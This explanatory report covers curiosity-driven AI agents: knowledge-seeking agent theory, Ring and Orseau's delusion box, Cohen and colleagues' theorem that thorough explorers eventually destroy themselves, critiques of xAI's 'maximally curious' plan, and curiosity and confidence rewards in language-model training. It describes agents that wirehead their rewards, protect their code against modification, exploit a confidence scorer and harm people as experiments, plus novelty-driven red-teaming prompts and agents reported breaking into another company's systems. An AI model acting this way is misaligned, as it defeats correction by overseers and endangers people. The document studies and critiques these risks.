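The rule fails when observations are random, as a prediction-error bonus does. A television that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random gives 10 bits of surprise every time, ten times as much as the lever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this type of agent entropy-seeking and notes that noise distracts it. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau conceded that his first agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen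 forever".

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced surprise with information gain. Once the agent has understood the television, each picture has the same probability in every world the agent still considers possible, so watching no longer helps it learn which world it is in. The result covers every computable world, including those with randomness, whereas the information-gain bonuses for neural networks only approximate it.

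Orseau and his co-authors also showed that the agent learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids actions leading to traps it cannot leave. Orseau explained in the interview that if every action in a trap leads to the same observation, the agent can predict everything perfectly but has nothing left to learn.

The proofs assume unlimited computing power. The ideal agent already knows what every program will output, so it would learn nothing from calculating the trillionth digit of π. A real machine has to calculate that digit and may well learn something from the result. Byrnes's example of an AGI that covers the Earth with computers to find more digits therefore doesn't apply to the ideal agent, but it might apply to an approximation of it.

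### A box that produces false observations

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can write any program it likes for the box, which then changes what the agent observes. They compared four ideal agents that differ in what they maximise:

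| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal among its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it has ruled out, weighted by probability | Does not use it consistently |

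The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. If r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box whenever it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box existing. For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box because it wrote the box's program. The agent can learn from the output, at most, that it is in one of the many worlds that contain such a box. To find out which one, it has to look at the world behind the box, which the false observations hide. Orseau explained in the interview that an agent can't add new knowledge to its surroundings because it already knows whatever it would put there.

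Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not fully prove it. Their argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The 2011 agent was also drawn to noise, and Orseau accepted that one could call this a form of self-delusion.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's own code. Under some simplifying conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and it only has to keep it there. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because a modified agent might no longer choose informative actions, but it continues to explore. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, in the sense that it would do what its utility function describes.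 Their model contains no people, so it can't show whether people would want such an agent near them.

### Exploring enough to be optimal everywhere

A purely knowledge-seeking agent does no useful work, so theorists have combined its way of exploring with an ordinary reward. They did this to fix a weakness in AIXI, which can stop exploring too soon.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. Button 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Button 1 gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards and nothing before that. The agent starts out believing there is a 25% chance that button 1 gives rewards from the first step and a 50% chance that it never does, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying button 1 once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if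 the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that button 1 will never give a reward. Another try would then be worth at most 0.455, so the agent presses button 0 forever, even if button 1 starts giving rewards at step 200.

An agent that is asymptotically optimal cannot make this mistake. There are two versions of the definition:

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero with probability 1.
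- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over its lifetime shrinks to zero.

Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's current position, so an agent that has fallen into a pit counts as optimal if it can do nothing better than sit there.

BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced, meets the weak standard. It maximises expected reward until the information it could gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, and then explores for a while like a knowledge-seeking agent. The threshold falls over time. Cohen and his co-authors designed the first agent to meet the strong standard, called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to gain as much information as possible in m steps. At each moment, it takes the next step of a given expedition with probability

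min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η·V}

where V is the expedition's expected information gain and η is a constant. The first term limits the time that Inq spends exploring. All one-step expeditions together get a probability of at most 1/2, two-step expeditions 1/6 and three-step expeditions 1/12. The second term makes Inq explore less as it runs out of things to learn. With the starting probabilities given earlier, the total amount of information it can expect to gain is finite, so its probability of exploring falls to zero, but it never stops altogether.

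### A theorem about trying everything

The 2020 paper proves that this much exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates the agent. The proof assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. Without this assumption, an agent could find near-maximal reward forever and reasonably stop exploring.

The first step of the proof is to show that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button a thousand times without result and never presses it again. There is a computable world that behaves exactly like the real one up to that point, but in which the next press brings maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell which of the two it is in. If it were in the second, it would keep passing up a value of 1 for something lower, so the gap would never close and the agent would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore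 press the button again, and the same reasoning applies after every further press. Cohen and colleagues prove the general result that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

The second step concerns plans that might destroy the agent. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps encountering some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some probability ε. If ε is 1%, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding the event after a hundred tries, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance after a thousand. The agent never stops trying such plans, so the event happens with probability 1 unless the event becomes inaccessible first.

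The theorem holds for any event, so it doesn't depend on a definition of destruction. For example, if the agent keeps having chances to burn down the building it is in, it will either burn it down or lose the ability to. The version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is nearly the same, but the opportunity has to come up in more than a vanishing share of the agent's life.

Calling an agent "incapacitated" is a judgement that goes beyond the mathematics. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world is different, because almost any useful ability also gives it a way to destroy itself, and point out that psychiatric hospitals worry even about patients having pens. The theorem would also hold for an agent whose operators had permanently removed every dangerous option,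 though such an agent might not be able to do much.

The result seems to conflict with the proof that Orseau's agent avoids traps, especially since BayesExp and Inq explore the way his agent does. The difference is probably how far ahead they look. A far-sighted knowledge seeker that fell into a trap would lose everything it could have learned later. Inq also considers one-step expeditions, which count only what the agent learns on that step, so jumping off a cliff can be the most informative action.

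### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to agents that explore enough to become optimal in every computable world. An agent trained with ICM or RND isn't guaranteed to explore that much. The Mario agent, for example, stopped making progress when it couldn't get past a pit, whereas a strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have had to keep trying sequences of key presses until one worked. The theorem also sets no time limit, so it doesn't predict that any particular agent will come to harm within a given period.

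Commenting on Cohen's forum post about *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that people don't need to explore like this, because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow and needn't keep testing whether they can fly. Cohen agreed about physics but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up some knowledge and risking destruction. Another reader asked why designers shouldn't just use an agent like AIXI, which stops exploring when it no longer seems worth the risk. Cohen answered that this depends entirely on the agent's starting beliefs, and that almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of them. AIXI balances learning and safety better than Inq does, but nobody can say that its balance is the right one.

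The result is useful in practice because it questions an assumption made in much of reinforcement learning theory, that an agent can recover from any mistake. The assumption holds in Atari, where the game restarts after every death, so an exploration method that works there may succeed because of the restarts.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and his co-authors suggest leaving the exploring to a mentor, who could be a person. Their agent, Mentee, maximises expected reward most of the time but sometimes hands control to the mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching, both about how the mentor behaves and about how the world works.

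If Mentee doesn't become ever more far-sighted, its probability of handing control to the mentor provably falls to zero, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Both results follow from the limited amount of information Mentee can gain. If it kept expecting to learn a significant amount from the mentor, it would keep asking, and would end up learning more than there was to know. Once watching the mentor teaches it nothing new, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's approach would do, and it switches to that approach if its own is worse.

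The guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since Mentee may never find the best strategy if its mentor doesn't. It also doesn't make the agent safe overall, because Mentee avoids reckless experiments but can still generalise badly and end up in disaster while pursuing reward. The mentor must be trustworthy but need not be able to recognise danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions merely because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar.

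They tested Mentee on a 10×10 grid. Some squares, all at least five moves from the start, held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Others held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee got more reward on average than its mentor and than three agents without a mentor: BayesExp, Inq, and an agent that repeatedly picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were real. These three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

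The comparison illustrates the theorem fairly, but it favours Mentee, because only Mentee had help from someone who knew where the traps were. It also left out an agent that maximises expected reward without deliberate exploration. Such an agent might have avoided many of the traps without a mentor.

### Musk's proposal

When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said that its AI should be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is far more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because an AI that has learned what is good has also learned what is bad and might flip from one to the other. He presented the idea only as the best he could come up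 with.

Scott Alexander quoted these remarks at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He liked the thinking behind them, since he also considers curiosity an important value and shares Musk's unease about AI companies locking in one group's current values. But he argued that a maximally curious AI would be dangerous, and that nobody could build one on purpose.

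### Would a curious AI leave people alone?

Alexander first argues that an AI's interest in people would do little to protect them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their experiments usually harm the flies. An AI fascinated by people might find their suffering as informative as their happiness, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group.

The information-gain formula supports him here, since it does not distinguish experiments on people from experiments on levers. Suppose an AI has eight equally likely theories of how a town would respond to famine, and all eight agree about how the town behaves when it has enough to eat. The AI gains no information by watching the well-fed town, but causing a famine could reveal which theory is right, a gain of 3 bits.

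He also argued that the AI's interest in people would wear off. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to experiments that treated rats worse. The formula supports this, because an agent can't expect to gain more information about something than it lacked at the start. An AI with a million equally likely theories of human society would gain about 20 bits by finding the right one. A real AI would be uncertain about far more, including the details of every individual life, but the total would still be finite. Once the AI could predict everything people did except any truly random behaviour, it would learn nothing more by keeping them around, because random behaviour, like television static, contains nothing to learn.

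Another objection, which Alexander raises, is that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles, and continue its research with simulations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way of producing truths. This seems the most serious problem with Musk's comparison. An inhabited Earth may well be more interesting than Mars, but a curious AI would compare it with whatever else it could make from the same materials. None of the theorems settles what that would be, because it depends on facts about people, simulations and physics.

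### Nobody knows how to install curiosity

Alexander and the authors of the supplement would reject the plan even if curiosity were a safe goal. AI companies shape a system's goals by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that earned reward for seeming curious might explore lost cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. Alexander lists several goals that it might have learned from this:

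- to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty;
- to understand everything that already exists, in which case it might stop people from having children, who would only complicate matters;
- to be surrounded by complexity, in which case it might replace people with random noise.

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents addresses two of these goals. The first resembles the goal of Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, and the third that of Orseau's entropy-seeking agent. An agent that maximised information gain would pursue neither, because it could learn nothing from an empty solar system or from noise. But this only helps a designer who can give an AI exactly that goal. Orseau and his colleagues could write the utility function down, but training a neural network does not guarantee that it will learn the intended goal,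 as with the agents that learned to collect keys they had no use for. The objection is stronger because three such similar notions of curiosity lead to an empty solar system, endless static and a well-run research programme, so a small error in training could matter a great deal.

Yudkowsky and Soares think events have already proved them right. In 2025, xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please, and that the problem was in the underlying model, not just its instructions. He proposed training new versions on data with the unwanted material removed. The episode shows xAI couldn't reliably get the behaviour it asked for. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because xAI was adjusting the instructions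 of a chatbot that wasn't trained as an information-seeking agent.

### The best case for a curious AI

The most promising defence rests on irreversibility. A far-sighted knowledge seeker avoids traps because they end learning, and human extinction would end its chance to learn more from living people, who keep producing new languages, theories and works of art. An AI with the rest of the solar system to study would give up little by leaving one planet alone, and if it were unsure whether it had missed something about us, waiting would be the cautious choice. Ring and Orseau's result implies that it would also have no reason to replace its real observations with false ones, as an AI that maximised reward might, so it would stay interested in the real world, including people.

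This argument gives a curious AI a reason not to wipe people out early on, which most arbitrary goals would not. But the AI would value people only for the information they provide, so a sufficiently detailed scan of everyone alive might serve it just as well. Alexander predicts that it would scan people before disposing of them. Even if the AI kept people alive, it would have no reason to keep them free or comfortable unless free and comfortable people were the most informative.

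The theorem of Cohen and colleagues further weakens the defence for an AI that explores as thoroughly as Inq. The theorem applies to human extinction as it does to any other event, so if the AI kept having opportunities to cause extinction, it would eventually do so or lose the ability, however interesting people were. This conclusion might not hold for an AI that was willing to leave some questions unanswered, but that AI would not be maximally curious.

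Musk could also reply that curiosity was never meant to be the whole plan, and Alexander allows for this possibility. Alexander would not object to an AI that had understanding the universe as one of its goals, but he worries about giving up control. If people build an AI that follows orders, they can order it to be curious and tell it to stop when it starts vivisecting someone. An AI whose deepest goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey. Ring and Orseau's model supports him, since their knowledge-seeking agent tries to prevent changes to its code, and an order to stop being curious would be such a change. Mentee is closer to what Alexander has in mind, because a person chooses the experiments, although it still uses information gain to decide when it needs to learn.

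## Curiosity and confidence rewards in language-model training

The curiosity terms that researchers have added to language-model training are far more modest than Musk's proposal. One method gives a model a small bonus for answers it was unlikely to give. Other researchers do the opposite and reward confident answers. Both groups report better results, at least for a while.

### Training on answers that a program can check

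A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then drawing one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a question, such as a maths problem, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and the reward comes only at the end of each answer.

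GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, compares the answers to a question with one another. It raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

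GRPO can reinforce only what the model already sometimes writes, so the model tends to settle on a few approaches. Researchers measure this loss of variety with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves the same 40% of problems and never the rest. The second model's pass@1 is higher, at 40% against 30%. But with 16 attempts per problem, the first solves 99.7% of problems and the second still solves 40%.

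Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, compared three related models on 60 competition problems, with 640 attempts at each problem. Learning from worked solutions had raised pass@k, but further reinforcement learning did not raise it again and made the model's answers much less varied. After this further training, the model could no longer solve some problems it had solved before, but it could solve some that it previously couldn't.

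### Paying for randomness

The usual warning sign is a fall in the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which means the probability has become concentrated on fewer tokens. An obvious remedy is a bonus for high entropy.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a plain entropy bonus made training collapse sooner. GRPO had been suppressing words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" in places where they were unlikely but could start a new line of reasoning. The bonus mostly made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more likely, and didn't bring the suppressed words back. This resembles the television in the maze, except that the model produces the noise itself.

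Their method protects unlikely tokens that have at least 2% of the top token's probability. It penalises the model for driving these tokens towards zero when they appear in answers with a negative advantage. If the top token has a probability of 0.8, the cutoff is 0.016, so "wait" at 0.03 qualifies for protection and "cost" at 0.001 does not. A model with 14 billion parameters averaged 60.17% on five maths benchmarks with this method, 2.66 points above earlier methods.

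### Curiosity-Driven Exploration

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a count bonus in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration). They converted each answer into a short code and counted how often each code appeared. Most answers received the same code or neighbouring ones, so the counts couldn't distinguish one line of reasoning from another.

They turned to the model's own probabilities. For an answer of T tokens, the perplexity bonus is based on

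B = −(1/T) × (sum of the log probabilities of the tokens)

This is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how unlikely a text is. If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11, and at 0.7 it is 0.36. The model then trains on

total reward = r + ω·min(|r|/κ, α·B)

Here r is 1 or −1, α scales the bonus, κ limits its size, and ω is a weight that can fall during training. Dai and colleagues set α to 1 and κ to 3. With ω = 1, a correct answer earns between 1 and 1.33, and a wrong one between −1 and −0.67. The cap prevents a wrong answer from ever earning more than a correct one. They warn that without it, the model might earn reward by writing unlikely but poor answers, though they describe no run in which this happened.

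Unlike ICM, which rewarded an agent for failing to predict its surroundings, this bonus rewards a model for writing something it rarely writes, whether or not it learns anything about the world.

The second bonus is closer to the disagreement methods used in mazes and games. It works with PPO, an algorithm that also trains a critic to estimate the reward an unfinished answer will earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads and used the standard deviation of their estimates as the bonus. PPO adds the bonus to the advantage after scaling it by 0.5 and capping it at a third of the advantage's size. The bonus's weight, ω, stays constant, but the bonus shrinks because the heads' estimates get closer together as training goes on. The estimates also varied less on training problems than on problems from two other datasets.

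Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 300 steps on about 17,000 maths problems. The table shows its average score on four maths benchmarks and its pass@16 on one of them, the AIME 2024 competition:

| Training | Average score | AIME 2024, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2 | 41.9 |
| GRPO, constant perplexity bonus | 48.2 | 39.0 |
| GRPO, perplexity bonus switched off partway | 50.6 | 48.5 |
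| PPO | 46.5 | 36.0 |
| PPO, 4 heads | 48.5 | 35.5 |
| PPO, 16 heads | 48.6 | 41.9 |

The untrained model averaged 9.2, so most of the improvement came from training against the answer key. The perplexity bonus added 2.4 points, and only when its weight fell during training. Switching the bonus off abruptly worked better than reducing its weight gradually, which reached 48.7 with a linear schedule and 49.7 with a cosine one. The gains are promising but small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 41.9 to 48.5 is about two more problems solved, and the tables give no error bars.

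The theory behind the critic bonus doesn't explain all of its results. Dai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, disagreement between heads approaches a count-based bonus multiplied by √((1 − ζ)/ζ), where ζ is the share of the data each head trains on. The predicted bonus is therefore zero when every head trains on all the data (ζ = 1). Yet the four-head run in the table, which used ζ = 1, scored about the same as a run with ζ = 0.5. Either heads that differ for other reasons are also useful, or the gain has little to do with counting.

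### Whether the perplexity bonus penalises confident errors

Dai and colleagues' perplexity bonus is never negative, so it reduces the penalty for every wrong answer. It reduces the penalty least for confident wrong answers, so their claim that it penalises confident mistakes is true only in comparison with other mistakes. With ω = 1, a wrong answer with B = 0.1 receives a reward of −0.9, and one with B = 0.3 receives −0.7.

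Their theorem likewise shows that, among wrong answers to a question, the more confident ones lose probability relative to the less confident ones. But the proof also covers a case in which an unsure wrong answer becomes more likely than before.

This can easily happen under GRPO's formula. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, four of them confident (B = 0.1) and four unsure (B = 0.3). Without a bonus, the model would learn nothing from them. With the bonus, the mean reward is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the confident answers have an advantage of −1 and the unsure ones +1. Training therefore encourages the unsure wrong answers as strongly as it would encourage correct answers to a question the model gets right half the time.

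Reducing ω to 0.01 would barely change this. The rewards would be −0.999 and −0.997, and dividing by their standard deviation would bring the advantages back to about −1 and +1. A fading bonus may therefore keep its full effect on such questions until it is switched off, which might be one reason the abrupt schedule did best.

This isn't necessarily a fault. If the model's usual answer is wrong, it can find the right one only by trying others, and it replaces a confident error with less confident attempts. But with the bonus, the model also learns from incorrect answers.

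Dai and colleagues also measured confidence during training. Under plain GRPO, the model was at first more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this gap gradually disappeared, which they call "calibration collapse". With the perplexity bonus, the gap lasted throughout training. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because the bonus also favours correct answers the model is less sure of, which would narrow the gap. The result is a good sign for the bonus, but it rests on average perplexities for one small model and doesn't show that the model's confidence became reliable in general.

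An exploration bonus may not produce more variety either. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) added a capped entropy term to the advantage and reported gains in both pass@1 and pass@k. But in *Guided-RLVR* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with this term, or with a bonus based on their internal representations, gave less varied answers to 500 maths problems than models trained with plain GRPO. They were comparing these bonuses with their own competing method, which inserts words such as "however" where the model is uncertain. They did not test CDE.

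### Rewarding confidence without an answer key

Writing answer keys is expensive, and for some questions nobody knows the answer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the key with the model's confidence. Their method, Intuitor, gives each answer a score called self-certainty and passes it to GRPO as the only reward. At each token, the score is

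self-certainty = −(average over the vocabulary of log(V·p))

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the probability of each. The reward for an answer is the average over its tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If each has a probability of 0.25, the score is 0. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it is 0.43, and with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 2.08.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 maths problems. The table gives its scores on a maths benchmark and two programming benchmarks:

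| Training | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO with the answer key | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| GRPO with the model's most common answer as the key | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Models trained with Intuitor came close to those trained with an answer key in maths and did better in programming, although they were trained only on maths. Some of the gains probably came from learning to respond properly. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, initially wrote repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt and scored 0.2% on a set of school maths problems. After training with Intuitor, it scored 71.1%.

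### How opposite rewards can both help

CDE's perplexity bonus rewards unlikely answers, while Zhao and colleagues tested the exact opposite reward, the average log probability of an answer's tokens. The two would cancel out if added with equal weights and no cap. The reported gains are still compatible because the two groups had different starting points.

Intuitor gained 6.8 points on MATH500 over a model without any reinforcement learning, but scored 2.4 points below training with the answer key. CDE's gain is over a model that was already training with the answer key. Before reinforcement learning, a model often spreads its probability over many answers and improves when it concentrates on the most likely one. After training with the answer key for a while, a model may concentrate on one answer too early, so rewarding unlikely answers can help.

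He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the first effect as sharpening. Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers to a question agree with its most common answer. If training rewards agreement, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the current model, the ideal update changes p to

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the formula, which has no term for correctness, raises a share of 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move the share in the same direction, but only part of the way each time.

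Sharpening can still raise accuracy a lot. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. On the other 40, it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, and the right answer and two other wrong answers 20% of the time each. Its accuracy is 32%. If it learns to always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 60%, although it has learned nothing about any of the questions. But its pass@16 falls from 99% to 60%, the kind of loss exploration bonuses are supposed to prevent.

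He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. The model's preferred answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

The answer key also makes the two rewards less similar than they look from their formulas. In CDE, the key determines which answers receive the most reward, and the capped bonus ranks answers within the correct and wrong groups. In Intuitor, confidence is the entire objective. Yang and colleagues show that a confidence reward can even be part of an exploration method. Their bonus rewards reasoning that makes the model more certain of its answer, but only if the answer is correct.

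Both kinds of reward may work best as a temporary stage. CDE's perplexity bonus worked best when it was switched off partway through training. When Zhao and colleagues gave Intuitor's reward and the answer-key reward equal weight, the model scored 63.2% on MATH500, no better than with the answer-key reward alone. When they used Intuitor's reward for one pass through the data and the answer-key reward for another, it scored 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with the answer-key reward.

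*Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that researchers often use next-token entropy to measure both exploration (high entropy) and exploitation (low entropy). But a model can be uncertain about wording while repeating the same method, or try a new method in predictable sentences. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that reducing entropy alone is not enough to improve a model.

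### How confidence rewards collapse

He et al. compared training a model against an answer key with training it against its own most common answer, a method called majority voting. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the same 17,000 maths problems as Dai et al. At first, majority voting did at least as well as the answer key. Then the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell. Careful tuning delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, but did not prevent it.

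The table lists other failures:

| Reward | Model | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Llama-3.1-8B | Failed by step 40 | He and colleagues |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-1.5B | The reward almost never matched the real key by step 200 | He and colleagues |
| Low entropy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Wrote the same character whatever the prompt, after a few updates | Zhao and colleagues |
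| Total log probability | Qwen2.5-3B | Answers became very short and accuracy fell | Zhao and colleagues |
| Average log probability | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answers became too long and training grew unstable | Zhao and colleagues |

Some failures of confidence rewards follow from how the rewards are calculated. If the reward is total log probability, every extra token lowers it, so the model gets a higher reward by stopping early. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive, but the model can then raise its average by adding predictable text. If the model is rewarded for low entropy, it can increase its reward by repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict.

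Self-certainty is harder to exploit, but a model can still learn to exploit it. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model score the answers. Around the hundredth update, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model, but a changing scorer makes the reward harder to audit, as RND's normalisation did.

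Even then, Intuitor needed adjusting. With the original settings, a 7-billion-parameter model tended to solve the problem and then go on to an unrelated one, and training made this worse. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per question fixed the problem. The runs were also short, since one pass through the 7,500 problems takes only about 59 updates at 128 problems per update. He and colleagues found that self-certainty and majority voting degraded more slowly than the other confidence rewards, so a short run could easily miss the decline.

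A developer might also miss the collapse, because the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. The developer chose this kind of reward because there was no answer key, but would need correct answers to at least a sample of questions to notice the drop.

### Why the models get worse instead of levelling off

Sharpening explains the early gains better than the later losses. In the example with 100 questions, sharpening alone should raise accuracy to 60% and keep it there. Something else must make the model fail questions it used to get right.

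Wrong labels are part of the cause. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found the same rise and fall with majority-vote labels, and showed that removing the wrong labels from training kept performance stable. As the model trained on its own wrong labels, its votes became less accurate, which produced more wrong labels.

But wrong labels don't always cause a collapse. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that its most common answer was almost always wrong. The model became highly confident in those wrong answers, yet it improved on two other problem sets. In separate tests with randomly chosen problems, training on 128 or fewer was stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. By the end, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32.

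*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both findings. An update on one problem also changes the model's answers to others, an effect missing from earlier theories, which treat each problem separately. When many updates share a direction, their effects add up and can outweigh what the model knew about each problem. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In a neural network, however, the instability could then move to another shared pattern, so removing one was not a complete fix.

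The same work found that collapse was more severe with more training problems and higher initial entropy, and that models that were confident at the start never collapsed, even in much longer training. He et al.'s claim that collapse is inevitable therefore seems too strong. In their own experiments, a model first trained on another model's worked solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout.

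This makes the effect of a confidence reward hard to predict. Two runs with the same formula can end differently depending on the starting model and the number of problems. He and colleagues made use of this by measuring how soon a model collapses under majority voting. Seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps, and those that collapsed later gained more from later training with a real answer key. The test needed less than a fifth of the tokens of full training.

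### Red-teaming, where novelty is part of the task

In red-teaming, testers look for prompts that make a model produce harmful output. A second language model can search for such prompts by reinforcement learning, but it tends to find a few that work and repeat them. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues added rewards for novelty so that the search would cover more kinds of failure. The prompts became more varied and were at least as effective as those from earlier methods. These prompts drew toxic responses even from a version of Llama 2 extensively trained to avoid them. The novelty bonus conflicts less with the designer's goal here, because a tester wants many different failures.

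### What developers disclose

The training experiments above used open models of up to 32 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen and Llama families. They show what these rewards can do, but not which ones companies use in their most capable systems.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes rewards for correct answers and for following a format. Another DeepSeek model, DeepSeekMath-V2, learns from rewards based on checking its own work, according to He and colleagues. Tencent researchers helped develop both CDE and the method for protecting unlikely tokens, but publishing these methods doesn't show that Tencent has used either in a product.

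A disclosure would have to cover all of training to be useful to an auditor. A developer that used CDE's most successful schedule could truthfully say that, by the end of training, the model was rewarded only for correct answers. As with the cleaning robot whose engineers had removed its bonus, an auditor could not tell from the final reward that there had been a bonus earlier.

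## Testing finished models for curiosity and other undeclared objectives

An auditor has to test the finished model to find out whether an earlier bonus gave it a lasting drive. Researchers have practised on language models in which they had planted a behaviour, and have tried to score commercial models for curiosity. In August 2026, investigators had to work out why hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

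### What an auditor can check

When a bonus is written in plain code, the developer can log it separately from the task reward. If an agent earns a total reward of 30 and the log shows that all of it came from the bonus, the agent has been training on novelty alone. A developer could have used such a log to spot the agents that jumped over skulls, but not the one that hallucinated the Oracle in NetHack, because that agent earned the full task reward.

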